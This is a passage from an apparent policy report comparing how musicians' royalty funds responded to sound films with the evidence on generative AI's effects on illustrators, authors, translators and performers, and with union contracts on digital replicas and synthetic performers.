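In its example, a musician has earned $1,000 in each of the five years, which gives weighted wages of $3,000. All musicians together have earned $10 million a year, or $30 million when weighted. If the pool contains $8 million, the musician receives:

$8,000,000 × ($3,000 ÷ $30,000,000) = $800.

A violinist who played on a hit receives no more than one who played for the same wages on a failure. This rule avoids the difficulty the British union faced in the 1990s, when it had to work out who had played on poorly documented old recordings. It also protects musicians from bad luck, since they rarely have control over which records sell. But somebody who stops recording receives nothing from the main pool after five years, even if people play their records for decades. The fund therefore pays recent contributors,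 some of whom may not have worked on any of the records that brought in the money.

Musicians also miss payments if nobody files the paperwork. CFM Local 820's *The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund*, written for musicians in Newfoundland and Labrador, estimates that they lose up to $250,000 a year because they do not record under union contracts. It calculates that four musicians who make a twelve-song album for a major release could share more than $7,000 over five years.

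In the year to April 2025, record companies paid the fund $15.3 million and the fund paid musicians $12.2 million, according to a copy of its tax return published by Siviq, a website that analyses non-profits' accounts. The return lists 11,783 employees. The fund has only a small staff, so nearly all of them must have been musicians receiving payments. If so, the average payment was a little over $1,000, though musicians who recorded often would have received much more and occasional players much less.

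Session musicians now receive larger sums under a 1995 law, which gave them a right to payment when some digital services transmit their recordings. Whiteman had failed to win this kind of right for radio. *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million In Royalties* (Griffin, 2023) reported that the fund handling this money had paid out more than $91 million to session musicians and singers, whether or not they belonged to a union. The Special Payments Fund's total income that year was $14.2 million, though the figures are not exactly comparable because the larger one includes singers and money from abroad. A legal right also covers musicians who have never worked under a union contract, and it does not depend on the union's next negotiation. The AFM's latest contract with the record companies was due to end in January 2026, and the two sides extended it to July (American Federation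 of Musicians, *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet*, 2026).

### Why income fell with record sales

Both funds depended on people buying records, and in the 2000s people began to buy single songs instead of whole albums. Local 802 AFM's *Cracking the Digital Code* (2009) used the country singer Carrie Underwood to show what this did to the Special Payments Fund:

| Sales | Payment to the fund |
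|---|---|
| 1 million CDs | About $30,000 |
| 1 million downloads of one song | About $3,850 |
| 1 million downloads of a ten-song album | About $38,500 |

A download of a whole album brought the fund slightly more than a CD did, but customers who wanted one song no longer had to buy the whole album. Underwood's company had to sell nearly eight single downloads to owe the fund as much as it did on one CD. Illegal copying, which the union was also fighting in these years, brought the fund nothing.

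The concert fund was in a worse position. In the 1980s the AFM had already made concessions on how much the companies paid into it. The union won payments on downloads for the Special Payments Fund in 2005, but in 2009 the concert fund still received money only from physical records. It was spending its remaining savings, and Local 802 warned its members that there would be no more money once those ran out.

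Both funds now receive money from streaming and have partly recovered. The Special Payments Fund's income rose from $10.9 million in the year to April 2021 to $14.2 million two years later, according to ProPublica's *Sound Recording Special Payments Fund*, and reached $15.8 million in 2025. The concert fund described its income as stable in 2025, but it paid for fewer than half as many performances as in 2004. Three companies supply about 97 per cent of what it receives from the record industry.

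A royalty keeps its value only if the contract covers whatever customers buy next and someone checks the payments. The Special Payments Fund audits the record companies. In 2013 it distributed $7.8 million from a settlement of claims going back as far as 2002, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *The Sound Recording Special Payments Fund Announces a Special Distribution*. That was about $780,000 a year for the ten years covered.

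### Contributors or the displaced

After the record companies agreed to pay, musicians had to decide whether the money should go to the people who made the recordings, those who lost work because of them, or both. Any levy on AI companies would present the same choice.

The case for paying contributors is that the product cannot exist without their work. They are also easier to find, because whoever hired them kept a record. But in the 1950s they were the musicians who had gained most from recording, and a fund reserved for them would have paid nothing to a displaced organist in Toledo. Displaced musicians had a case for payment because they had lost far more. However, paying them left the recording musicians bearing much of the cost, with little say in how the union spent the money. Petrillo could outvote the recording musicians, but the fund depended on people willing to record for his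 union.

Splitting the money kept both groups in one union. Kenin's letter promised recording musicians half, but in the year to April 2025 they received about 73 per cent. The Special Payments Fund paid them $12.2 million, while the concert fund awarded about $4.6 million in US dollars.

The concert fund was also a poor test of paying displaced musicians, because it never tried to identify them. It hired musicians who could still play, wherever a union local could arrange a concert, so a pianist who had given up music in 1930 could not benefit. In Washington, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the union local had used only a simple rule to list 101 displaced musicians within a year of the dismissals. With similar lists from other cities, the trustee could at least have looked for those still alive in 1948.

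## How far generative AI resembles the talkies

The AFM could count its displaced musicians because they had paid a union tax out of steady wages. Nobody has an equally good record for generative AI, since many illustrators, translators and novelists work for themselves and lose commissions instead of jobs. Economists have therefore studied markets that AI entered earlier or more heavily than others. The best of these studies find losses, mostly smaller than the theatre musicians', but they measure uploads, sales or job advertisements more often than incomes.

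### Illustration and stock images

In October 2022 an American company launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at the style of Japanese comics and animation. By November, AI made about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv, the largest website for such art, but only 4 per cent of new comics. The generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) therefore used comic artists as a comparison group, much as Koenig used towns without a television station.

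Illustrators who were already on the site cut their monthly uploads by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists. Those who regularly linked to sites selling their work cut theirs by 14.3 per cent. Viewers also bookmarked fewer of the illustrations. Uploads fell most among artists who drew the characters that AI users favoured, which suggests that competition contributed to the decline, as well as fear or protest.

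Comic artists also faced some competition from AI, so the true effect may be larger. But the data end in March 2023, and an illustrator who posts less does not necessarily earn less.

Evidence from stock images bears more directly on income. Businesses subscribe to online marketplaces to get pictures for articles and advertisements, and the artist receives a share of the price. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied one large marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. The marketplace barred AI images from subjects involving brand names, which served as the comparison group. The latest estimates, in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), are that total sales rose by 82 per cent, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28 per cent and the number of artists actively producing them fell by 29 per cent.

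If almost all the images sold before the change were made without AI, every 100 earlier sales became 182, of which 72 were of images made without AI:

182 − 72 = 110 sales of AI images.

By this rough estimate, about a quarter of the AI sales (28 of 110) replaced sales of other images, and the rest were additional. These figures are uncertain. A year earlier, Goldberg and Lam estimated the rise in total sales at 39 per cent, less than half the new figure. Artists could also have moved into the subjects where the marketplace barred AI, which would make the losses elsewhere look larger than they were. Some of the missing 29 per cent may have switched to selling AI images.

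### Novels, translation and freelance writing

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, using detection software to estimate how much of each novel AI had written. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles and 12 per cent of early sales. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

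Over roughly the same period, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. This drop exaggerates the harm because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. By 2026 it included many older titles whose best sales weeks had passed, so average revenue would have fallen even without AI.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran a fairer test, which counts each book's revenue only up to 90 days after release. On that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre AI had entered latest and least, where earnings rose by 35 per cent. This pattern fits the idea that AI books were crowding out the others. But eight genres is a small sample, the genres differ in other ways, and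 revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell.

Translators were losing work to machines before generative AI arrived. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found fewer translators employed where people used it more. A second method, designed to remove other local influences, gave the same result. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of newer studies of websites where clients advertise freelance jobs, concludes that language work has been more exposed to replacement, while some technical work has benefited. Demirci and colleagues, as summarised in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), found that advertisements for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual work, and those for image creation fell by 17 per cent. The first figure combines writers with programmers,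 and neither measures changes in pay for freelancers who still found work.

### Music, voice and screen acting

In music, the supply of AI work has grown much faster than the audience for it. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and it pays no royalties on those. If 85 per cent of current AI streams were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams.

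These figures do not show that listeners dislike AI music. In a survey of 9,000 people for Deezer, 97 per cent could not pick out the AI songs in a blind test. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low listening. A day's uploads by human musicians would also have a small share, because new tracks compete with decades of older recordings. Theatre owners decided in 1928 that audiences would hear recorded music, whereas Deezer's managers have so far chosen not to recommend AI tracks. A service that could save money by recommending them might choose differently.

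The broadest evidence on American artists is more reassuring. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that language models could do or help with. Music directors and composers scored 0.70, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings followed a similar path in the more exposed occupations and the others. Hours rose more clearly than pay. Employment growth was weaker in some of the exposed occupations in 2023, but Makridis describes the employment results as uncertain in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, a summary of the method published by the Association for Cultural Economics International.

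This comparison would miss any loss that hit all artists equally. Average earnings also leave out people who have left the occupation, just as the average wage of theatre musicians in 1931 left out those the theatres had dismissed. The low score for actors reflects what language models can do, but software that imitates voices and faces is a greater threat to them. No one appears to have published a comparable estimate of the work voice actors have lost.

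Screen work has only industry totals. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculates that the American film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of its total. That is closer to the scale of the theatre musicians' losses, but it covers all kinds of employees, and Politano also points to company mergers, production moving abroad and competition from social media. Politano thinks the best sign of AI's influence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. This pattern makes a general recession an unlikely cause, but social media could also have produced it.

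### Surveys and forecasts

Creators themselves report larger losses. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46 per cent said they had lost work because a client used generative AI, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. *AI冲击插画行业* (2026), an account of the survey in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, adds that among those who could estimate the loss, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the year and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The association also blamed a weak economy and years of shrinking budgets. In a Society of Authors survey cited in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), 36 per cent of British translators said they had lost work to AI.

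People who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys, and freelancers often have to guess why a client stopped calling. Lost work can also coincide with higher income. In a survey by another British trade body, covered in PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), the 600 respondents reported that their income had risen by 10 per cent. Questions about income produce lower figures. In a survey described in The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, about 12 per cent of Japanese creative workers said AI had reduced their income. In another, of about 300 visual artists and designers, the share was 22 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

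Forecasts are weaker evidence still. Wendel cites a study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, which estimated that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect money for creators, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The news agency's similar forecast about sound films in 1928 was right about the direction but far too high.

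### What each technology replaces

Sound films replayed performances by a few hundred well-paid studio musicians. A generative model produces new works after training on a vast number of existing ones, and developers have mostly neither paid the creators of those works nor asked their permission.

As a result, the people whose work goes into the machine and those whose jobs it takes overlap much more than they did in 1929. Translators, for example, have for years used translation memories, databases that store each sentence with its translation for reuse. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) argues that these databases also turned translators' judgements into material from which machines could learn. Researchers first developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, largely for machine translation. A translator who loses commissions may therefore have helped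 to build the replacement, unlike a cinema organist. But the claim for contributed work and the claim for lost work still differ in size, because the translators who contributed the most words did not necessarily lose the most clients.

Generative AI can also do more kinds of work than the talkies could. The talkies replaced musicians' live playing, but someone still had to compose the score. Generative models can compose, write and draw, so displaced creators have fewer safe neighbouring occupations to move into. Some of the remaining work is fixing AI output. In the British illustrators' survey, 62 per cent had received AI images in a client's brief, and 36 per cent had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. Nearly a third were under pressure to accept lower fees.

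On the other hand, creators can use generative AI themselves, whereas an organist could not have stayed in business by buying a Vitaphone. Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers interviewed for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing human work, and 13 were in both groups. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer, said a logo that used to take three to five days now takes at most 15 minutes. A designer who works that fast can serve more clients, but competitors can do the same, and clients will expect to pay less.

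The form of employment may matter most for cushioning displaced workers. A theatre musician lost a whole job, on a known date, from a known employer. Musicians could therefore demand notice or dismissal pay, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could list those dismissed, as it did in Washington. An illustrator who gets eight commissions this year instead of twelve has no dismissal date, and clients may simply not have offered the other four. A fund for displaced illustrators would have to use another test of eligibility, such as a fall in declared income, and would then also pay people whose income had fallen for other reasons.

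### Bargaining power after training

Petrillo's recording ban worked because record companies eventually needed new songs, which their back catalogues could not supply. A trained model can produce new songs indefinitely, even if every musician in the country stops recording, because refusing new work does not withdraw the works that developers have already used.

Creators also have less bargaining power than the studio musicians had, because there are far more of them. In 1929 a few hundred studio musicians could have stopped the recording of soundtracks if they had all refused to play. Generative AI models draw on the work of millions of people, so developers can do without almost any one of them.

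Unlike a strike, copyright can address copying that has already happened. Whiteman lost in 1940 partly because the radio station had played his records without copying them, whereas training involves copying. American courts are deciding whether that copying counts as fair use, an exception that depends partly on how it affects the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by authors, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that a flood of competing AI books might count against a developer, but found no evidence of one in that case. Chakrabarty and colleagues have since supplied some evidence, but they also note that competition without copying does not infringe copyright. A novelist whose books no developer copied would therefore have no claim, however many readers she lost. Where a publisher or record company owns the copyright, the creator may not control the claim.

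Developers may also need new material. Goldberg and Lam warn that if AI drives out other artists, there will be less original work to train future models on. That scarcity should make fresh or specialised work more valuable, but it would not necessarily help most creators. A developer needs only enough good material, and could pay a small number of people well, as the Hollywood studios did.

Unions whose members are still needed for the next production have something closer to Petrillo's power. A film studio that wants actors on set next month has to settle with their union when the contract expires, even if it already has models trained on old films. The union will keep this power only as long as studios cannot make films without its members.

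Public opinion gives creators some influence, though possibly less than they hope. Politano reports that media companies are secretive about using AI, partly because they fear a backlash. The publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an analysis found that AI had written most of it. But readers have bought plenty of unlabelled AI novels, and the buyers of stock images chose AI pictures that were labelled. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to offer a switch that hides AI music, which 45 per cent of streaming users in its survey said they wanted. The number who turn it on will be better evidence than the survey, but still limited, because the switch is free to use, as the Music Defense League's coupon was.

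The companies' second reason for secrecy is more useful to creators. American copyright protects only what a human has created, so a studio that lets AI make a film may be unable to stop others from copying it. Theatre owners had no such reason to keep an orchestra. But the law does not say how many people a company must employ, and a few writers and editors might be enough to secure the copyright.

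### Freelancers and competition law

American employees may bargain together and strike, which is why the government's antitrust case against Petrillo's first ban failed. Most freelancers lack this protection. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) explains that they cannot form a legally recognised union or bargain collectively without violating competition law. The law treats each of them as a separate business, so illustrators who agreed on a minimum fee, or agreed not to sell drawings to an AI company until it paid more, could face the same charges as manufacturers who fix prices.

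The rule exists to protect customers from cartels, which makes more sense when the sellers are large companies than when an illustrator is negotiating with one of the richest companies in the world. It also leaves the least secure workers with the least power to bargain. In the interviews for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, freelancers were generally more worried about losing work to AI than company employees were, and some had already lost it.

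Freelancers can still refuse work individually, campaign for new laws and join copyright lawsuits. They can also let an organisation license their works collectively, as composers did for radio, though competition law restricts how such organisations set prices. None of these replaces the AFM's strongest sanction against its own members, which was to bar them from other union work. An illustrators' association has no jobs to withhold from a member who sells to an AI company.

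### Whether the parallel misleads

Makridis draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of recording. Recordings created new markets and concerts survived, although people had feared that the phonograph would end live music. Photography reduced the demand for painted portraits, but painting survived. On this view, generative AI will change what artists do without eliminating them, and the steady earnings up to 2024 are an early sign that they will survive.

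A growing market did not protect theatre musicians. Cinema attendance was rising while owners dismissed their orchestras, and most of the musicians' jobs disappeared even though music survived. Similarly, total sales of stock images rose while sales of those made without AI fell. The gains from AI have often gone to newcomers. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5 per cent of established artists switched to working mainly with AI, and illustrators who joined after NovelAI's launch posted about nine-tenths of the AI images.

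A better reason to doubt the parallel is that theatre musicians lost about half of their jobs within a few years, whereas the measured effects of generative AI are mostly between 10 and 30 per cent, even in markets chosen because they were heavily exposed. If the effects grow no larger, remedies designed for mass unemployment would be too drastic, and creators might gain more from better fees and contracts than from a fund for the displaced.

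But the most reassuring studies are also the oldest. The Pixiv data end in early 2023 and Makridis's in 2024, and models have improved a lot since. AI novels did not reach a fifth of sales in the Amazon sample until 2026. The talkies also began slowly, and a study of musicians' wages that ended in the summer of 1927, when few theatres had sound equipment, would have found almost no harm.

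## Union contracts on AI in film, television, games and music

Since 2023 three American unions have negotiated over AI with the companies that hire their members. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters. SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors, singers and video-game performers, and the AFM still represents instrumentalists. The unions have won far more control over digital replicas than over AI training or the replacement of performers.

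### What the 2023 strikes won

The Writers Guild ended a 148-day strike in September 2023. Rutgers reported that its new contract regulated AI and set minimum staffing for writers' rooms, the teams that plan a television series. Studios agreed to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI, and not to force writers to use AI tools, according to the A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

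Screen actors also struck that year and won the right to consent and be paid when a producer made or used a digital replica of them. According to SAG-AFTRA, producers also needed an actor's consent before using the actor's name and features in an AI prompt to create an invented performer whose eyes, ears, nose or mouth were recognisably the actor's.

When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire an actor who withheld consent, SAG-AFTRA replied that "the short answer is yes", so the right to refuse gave less protection to actors who needed the job. The contract did not restrict AI training, but the union said it could return to the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training required consent.

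### Consent and pay for digital replicas

In 2026 the studios, bargaining through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), proposed a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to give the industry more stability. *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (SAG-AFTRA, 2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of votes favoured the deal. Only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*), so about one in six eligible members voted for it. Actors ratified four-year television animation contracts that October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

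Most of the new film and television terms, set out in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), close gaps in the rules on replicas. A replica that a producer builds from a film's own footage now clearly has the same protection as one made by scanning the actor. Producers can still alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within the script, but the actor must have received that script by the last day of filming the scene, so producers cannot justify a change by writing a new script afterwards.

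If a producer uses a replica that someone else made, the actor must now receive at least the union's minimum daily rate. The actor also receives residuals (payments for later showings) if a live performance would have earned them. Before 2026 there was no minimum. For productions that begin filming from July 2027, studios will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

The rule on strikes may prove the most valuable. Record companies got through the recording bans of the 1940s partly by releasing stockpiled recordings, but a studio with replicas of its cast could make new scenes while the actors were on strike. The 2026 contract prohibits this when the replica requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

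Actors who refuse to be scanned are still in a weak position. A producer now needs an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan but does not have to volunteer it, and the summary lists no protection for an actor who refuses and loses the job.

Commercials have the clearest pay terms. Under the contract published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), an advertiser that uses a replica in place of an actor's live performance pays 1.5 minimum session fees, plus the usual fees for showing the commercial. The actor must have agreed to a reasonably specific description of the performance. In the contract's example, an actor in a yoghurt commercial agrees to a replica that floats through the house to suggest lightness. The advertiser may then put the replica on a magic carpet, but it needs fresh consent to show the actor meditating on a mountain.

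The advertisers secured a limit of their own. Producers may continue to alter performances with the digital tools they have long used, even if those tools contain some AI, according to *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025), an account by the advertisers' lawyers.

Within 90 days of a game's release, video-game companies must report which characters used a replica and how they calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The contract runs until October 2028 and raises minimum pay by about 26 per cent in four steps.

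### The "Tilly tax"

A replica is based on a real performer, whom the producer can ask for consent and pay. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that seems human but imitates nobody identifiable, so an actor who loses a role to one has no right of consent. Before the 2026 talks, the press expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a fee for using synthetic performers and called it the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Fortune (2026) quoted the union's executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as calling collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI.

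Accounts of the proposal varied. EMARKETER's *SAG-AFTRA's proposed 'Tilly tax' may erase AI talent's cost advantage* reported that it would cover replicas as well as synthetic performers, and that studios might pay a royalty into a union fund. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* described a fee on synthetic performers alone, equal to what a union member would have earned in the role. Producers would have paid the fee into a compensation fund, but TheWrap did not say which actors the fund would have helped.

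The studios refused, and two studio sources told TheWrap that they would not accept a fee on something they had not yet done. Studios have generally resisted setting terms for technology with no record of use, which is hard to price. But the theatre musicians' experience shows why a union would not want to wait, since their strikes lost most of their effect once theatres installed sound equipment.

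The union accepted a test instead. Studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances", and said they did not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brought "significant additional value" compared with what a real actor, or a digital replica of one, could do. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that synthetic performers and replicas have very similar capabilities, so a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a person would have to explain why a replica, for which the actor is paid, could not perform it.

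A studio must also notify the union and bargain. If they cannot agree, the union can take the case to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wage a human actor would have earned. This could cost a studio more than the fee would have, but the fee would have been due automatically, whereas the union must win its case to collect damages, and the contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argued that this uncertainty will deter studios. He expected each case to take about a month, which is a long delay for a production with a filming schedule.

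Advertisers had already accepted a fee for synthetic performers in 2025. If a commercial also has a human principal performer, they pay at least 1.5 session fees per synthetic performer to the union's health and pension plans, and they may not use synthetic performers primarily or materially to save money. If a commercial has only synthetic performers, the advertiser and the union negotiate the amount, "if any". Under a related arrangement for singers, a record label that makes a track with a purely synthetic voice pays the contract's streaming royalties into an existing fund, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025).

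| | Charged on | Amount | Paid into | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record royalty, 1943 | Records sold | 0.7% of the price of a 35-cent record | The AFM's fund for free concerts | $4.5 million in just over four years |
| Commercials fee, 2025 | Each synthetic performer | At least 1.5 session fees | Health and pension plans | In force |
| Singers' terms | Each purely synthetic voice track | Streaming royalties under the contract | Sound Recordings Distribution Fund | In force |
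| "Tilly tax", 2026 | Each synthetic performer | An actor's pay for the role | A compensation fund | Dropped |

The 1943 royalty was small enough for record companies to keep paying it, so it raised money every year. A fee as large as an actor's wage is meant to stop companies from using synthetic performers. If it works, actors keep their work and the fee raises no money. If advertisers pay it anyway, the money goes to benefit plans for performers with enough union earnings to qualify. An actor who has lost all her work to synthetic performers might eventually draw a pension she had already earned, but would probably lose her health insurance. The 1943 fund had a similar weakness, because it helped only displaced musicians who could still play.

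A high fee also encourages companies to avoid it, as Petrillo's 5 per cent charge on filmed television did in the 1950s. An advertiser today could hire a producer with no union contract, or try to negotiate a lower payment for a commercial with no humans in it.

The commercials contract also supports a fund for performers who have lost money, though not because of AI. In 2022 SAG-AFTRA accepted a cap on what performers could earn from one class of television use, set at $20,000 per cycle for principal performers on camera. The union and the advertisers then created the Digital Transition Impact Mitigation Fund. SAG-AFTRA wrote to members asking those affected to identify themselves, and warned that the fund could not make up all their losses. Advertisers now contribute an extra 0.05 per cent, or $500 per million dollars of performers' pay. These performers could point to their earnings under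 the old terms, whereas an actor who was never cast has no comparable evidence of a loss.

### Minimum staffing and cover between jobs

Unlike the minimum-orchestra rules for musicians, the film and television contract does not require a particular number of human actors. The commercials contract comes closer, because an advertiser must hire 45 registered extras before it can fill out a crowd with unregistered people, and replicas do not count towards the 45.

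Writers have a stronger rule, which requires some series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. From January 2027 it will also cover pay television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' room overlaps with production for up to three weeks. The rule guarantees jobs whether or not the studio uses AI, but it does not protect any individual writer.

Health insurance took priority in the writers' 2026 talks. The WGA expects the contract to bring its health fund at least $321 million more over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. In return, the union accepted cuts that will hurt some writers who are between jobs. A writer who earns $100,000 a year has been collecting one point a year towards extended cover, and ten years of points would provide a year of insurance without work. From 2027, writers must earn $200,000 in a year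 to receive a point. The WGA attributes the cuts to rising medical costs and a shrinking industry and does not mention AI, but a writer who loses work to AI will also have less insurance to fall back on.

### Past work used for training

Ulaby (2026) reported in April that the writers' contract was expected to contain rules on licensing for AI training. Under the final terms, a company that licenses scripts, or the films and series made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the WGA in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot stop the licence or require the company to pay.

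Film and television actors received much the same right, but with more conditions. A studio must notify SAG-AFTRA only if an unaffiliated company is paying for the licence and plans to train a commercial system for public use, so a studio that trains a model on its own films for internal use owes no notice under this clause. The Directors Guild, which had made AI one of its three priorities, reached its own four-year deal in June (DGA, 2026).

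Actors in commercials did better than the writers, because an advertiser may not use their work to train generative AI, or let anyone else do so, without the union's consent. SAG-AFTRA can charge for that consent, whereas the writers' right to a discussion gives them mainly information. However, under the AI terms, an advertiser that transfers its rights in a commercial is no longer responsible for what the new owner does with it.

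### The AFM's dispute with the record labels

The AFM reached its film and television agreement in 2024 without a strike. The agreement gave musicians new health contributions and their first streaming residuals, according to AFM Local 47's *AFM Musicians Ratify Motion Picture Agreements*. AMPTP's *The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) Ratifies Contract* mentions "guardrails and compensation around the use of AI" but gives no amounts.

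The record labels have been harder to persuade. Their contract with the AFM covers major-label recordings in the United States and Canada. Beyond session pay, musicians share in sales and streams only through funds such as the Special Payments Fund, according to AFM's *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026). It is less clear what the labels owe musicians when they license a whole catalogue to an AI company.

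The American Federation of Musicians sued in June 2026, accusing Universal and Warner of breaking the union's contract by licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*). *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) identifies the companies as Suno and Udio, which generate music.

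In October the AFM began a public campaign for new contract terms. It wants musicians to be able to refuse AI uses of their recordings, to be credited when developers train on them, and to be paid from the labels' licensing deals. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, said that labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry", according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid*. AFM's *Human Made Human Paid* says talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November.

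The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a commentary from an artists' rights site, says the dispute raises the larger question of whether owning the copyright in a recording lets a label license the performances on it. The labels can argue that they paid for the sessions, took the risk that the records would fail, and need one owner who can license each recording, since otherwise a single violinist could block an album. This is an argument against giving every player a veto, but the labels could still share the licensing money with the players, as they already do with streaming income.

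Disclosure of AI use has advanced outside the union contracts. In July 2026 the record industry introduced two labels for tracks, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", with SAG-AFTRA's support (ARIA, 2026). The labels tell listeners how a recording was made, but they do not credit the musicians whose work trained the model, as the AFM wants.

### Enforcement

Most of these terms have little or no public record of enforcement. The AFM's lawsuit is the main test of whether a union can collect from AI licences under an existing contract. Terms on synthetic performers should be easy to check, because the performers appear on screen and the benefit plans must tell SAG-AFTRA about each payment they receive for one. The advertisers and the union also plan an automated service to monitor commercials. Training is much harder to detect, because a union cannot see which films a studio has used and depends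 on the company to report its own licences.

Union contracts also do not cover people who work without one, though they may influence the terms other people get. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) reports that many companies are drafting replica agreements for non-union performers to satisfy state laws that may apply to them later. Entertainment lawyers at the roundtable also discussed whether the "significant additional value" test could shape the next commercials contract, due in 2028.

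### A replicated performer and a colleague who is not hired

Suppose an actor has appeared in one commercial, and the advertiser uses her replica in a second one instead of hiring a colleague. The contract charges $3,000 for 13 weeks on streaming services. With an assumed session fee of $1,000, and leaving out the fees that keep a commercial available for later use, she receives:

1.5 × $1,000 + $3,000 − $1,000 = $3,500.

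The advertiser may subtract $1,000 because the contract lets it count one session fee towards the $3,000. The colleague receives nothing. If the advertiser uses a synthetic performer beside a human actor instead, the benefit plans receive the fee:

| Used in the second commercial | Replicated actor | Colleague not hired | Benefit plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | $3,500 | $0 | About $700 |
| Synthetic performer | No replica | $0 | About $2,400 or $4,800 |

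The last figure depends on an ambiguous sentence in the contract. The advertiser owes either the whole $3,000 or only the benefit contributions on it, which are 19.95 per cent for advertisers in the bargaining group. The smaller total is more plausible because advertisers who use synthetic performers to save money owe a human's full pay as a separate penalty, which would add nothing if every advertiser already paid that much.

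Recording sessions produce a similar division. Under contract terms published by SAG-AFTRA, a label that releases a track with a replica of a session singer's voice must have her written consent for the specific use and pay her at least the rate for three "sides", the contract's unit for recorded songs. A session violinist whose recording helps to train a music model is not yet entitled to a comparable payment, though that could change if the AFM wins its lawsuit or negotiates a better contract.

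A violinist who stops getting sessions does have a small cushion, because the Special Payments Fund counts the last five years of union wages. If the musician in the fund's example, who received $800 on recording wages of $1,000 a year, lost all that work and nothing else changed, the payments would be:

| Year without work | Payment |
|---|---|
| First | $533 |
| Second | $320 |
| Third | $160 |
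| Fourth | $53 |
| Fifth | $0 |

The total is $1,067, slightly more than one year of the lost wages. A younger violinist who never got a session would receive nothing.

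## Paying for training: licences, settlements and levies

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and few AI developers have signed one. Most creators who want developers to pay for training therefore depend on copyright or on new laws. A developer can buy a licence, pay a settlement after copying works without permission, or pay a levy if legislators impose one. Developers were already paying for licences and settlements by late 2026. India's government had proposed a compulsory payment, but its work on the plan had stalled.

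### Record labels' deals with Suno and Udio

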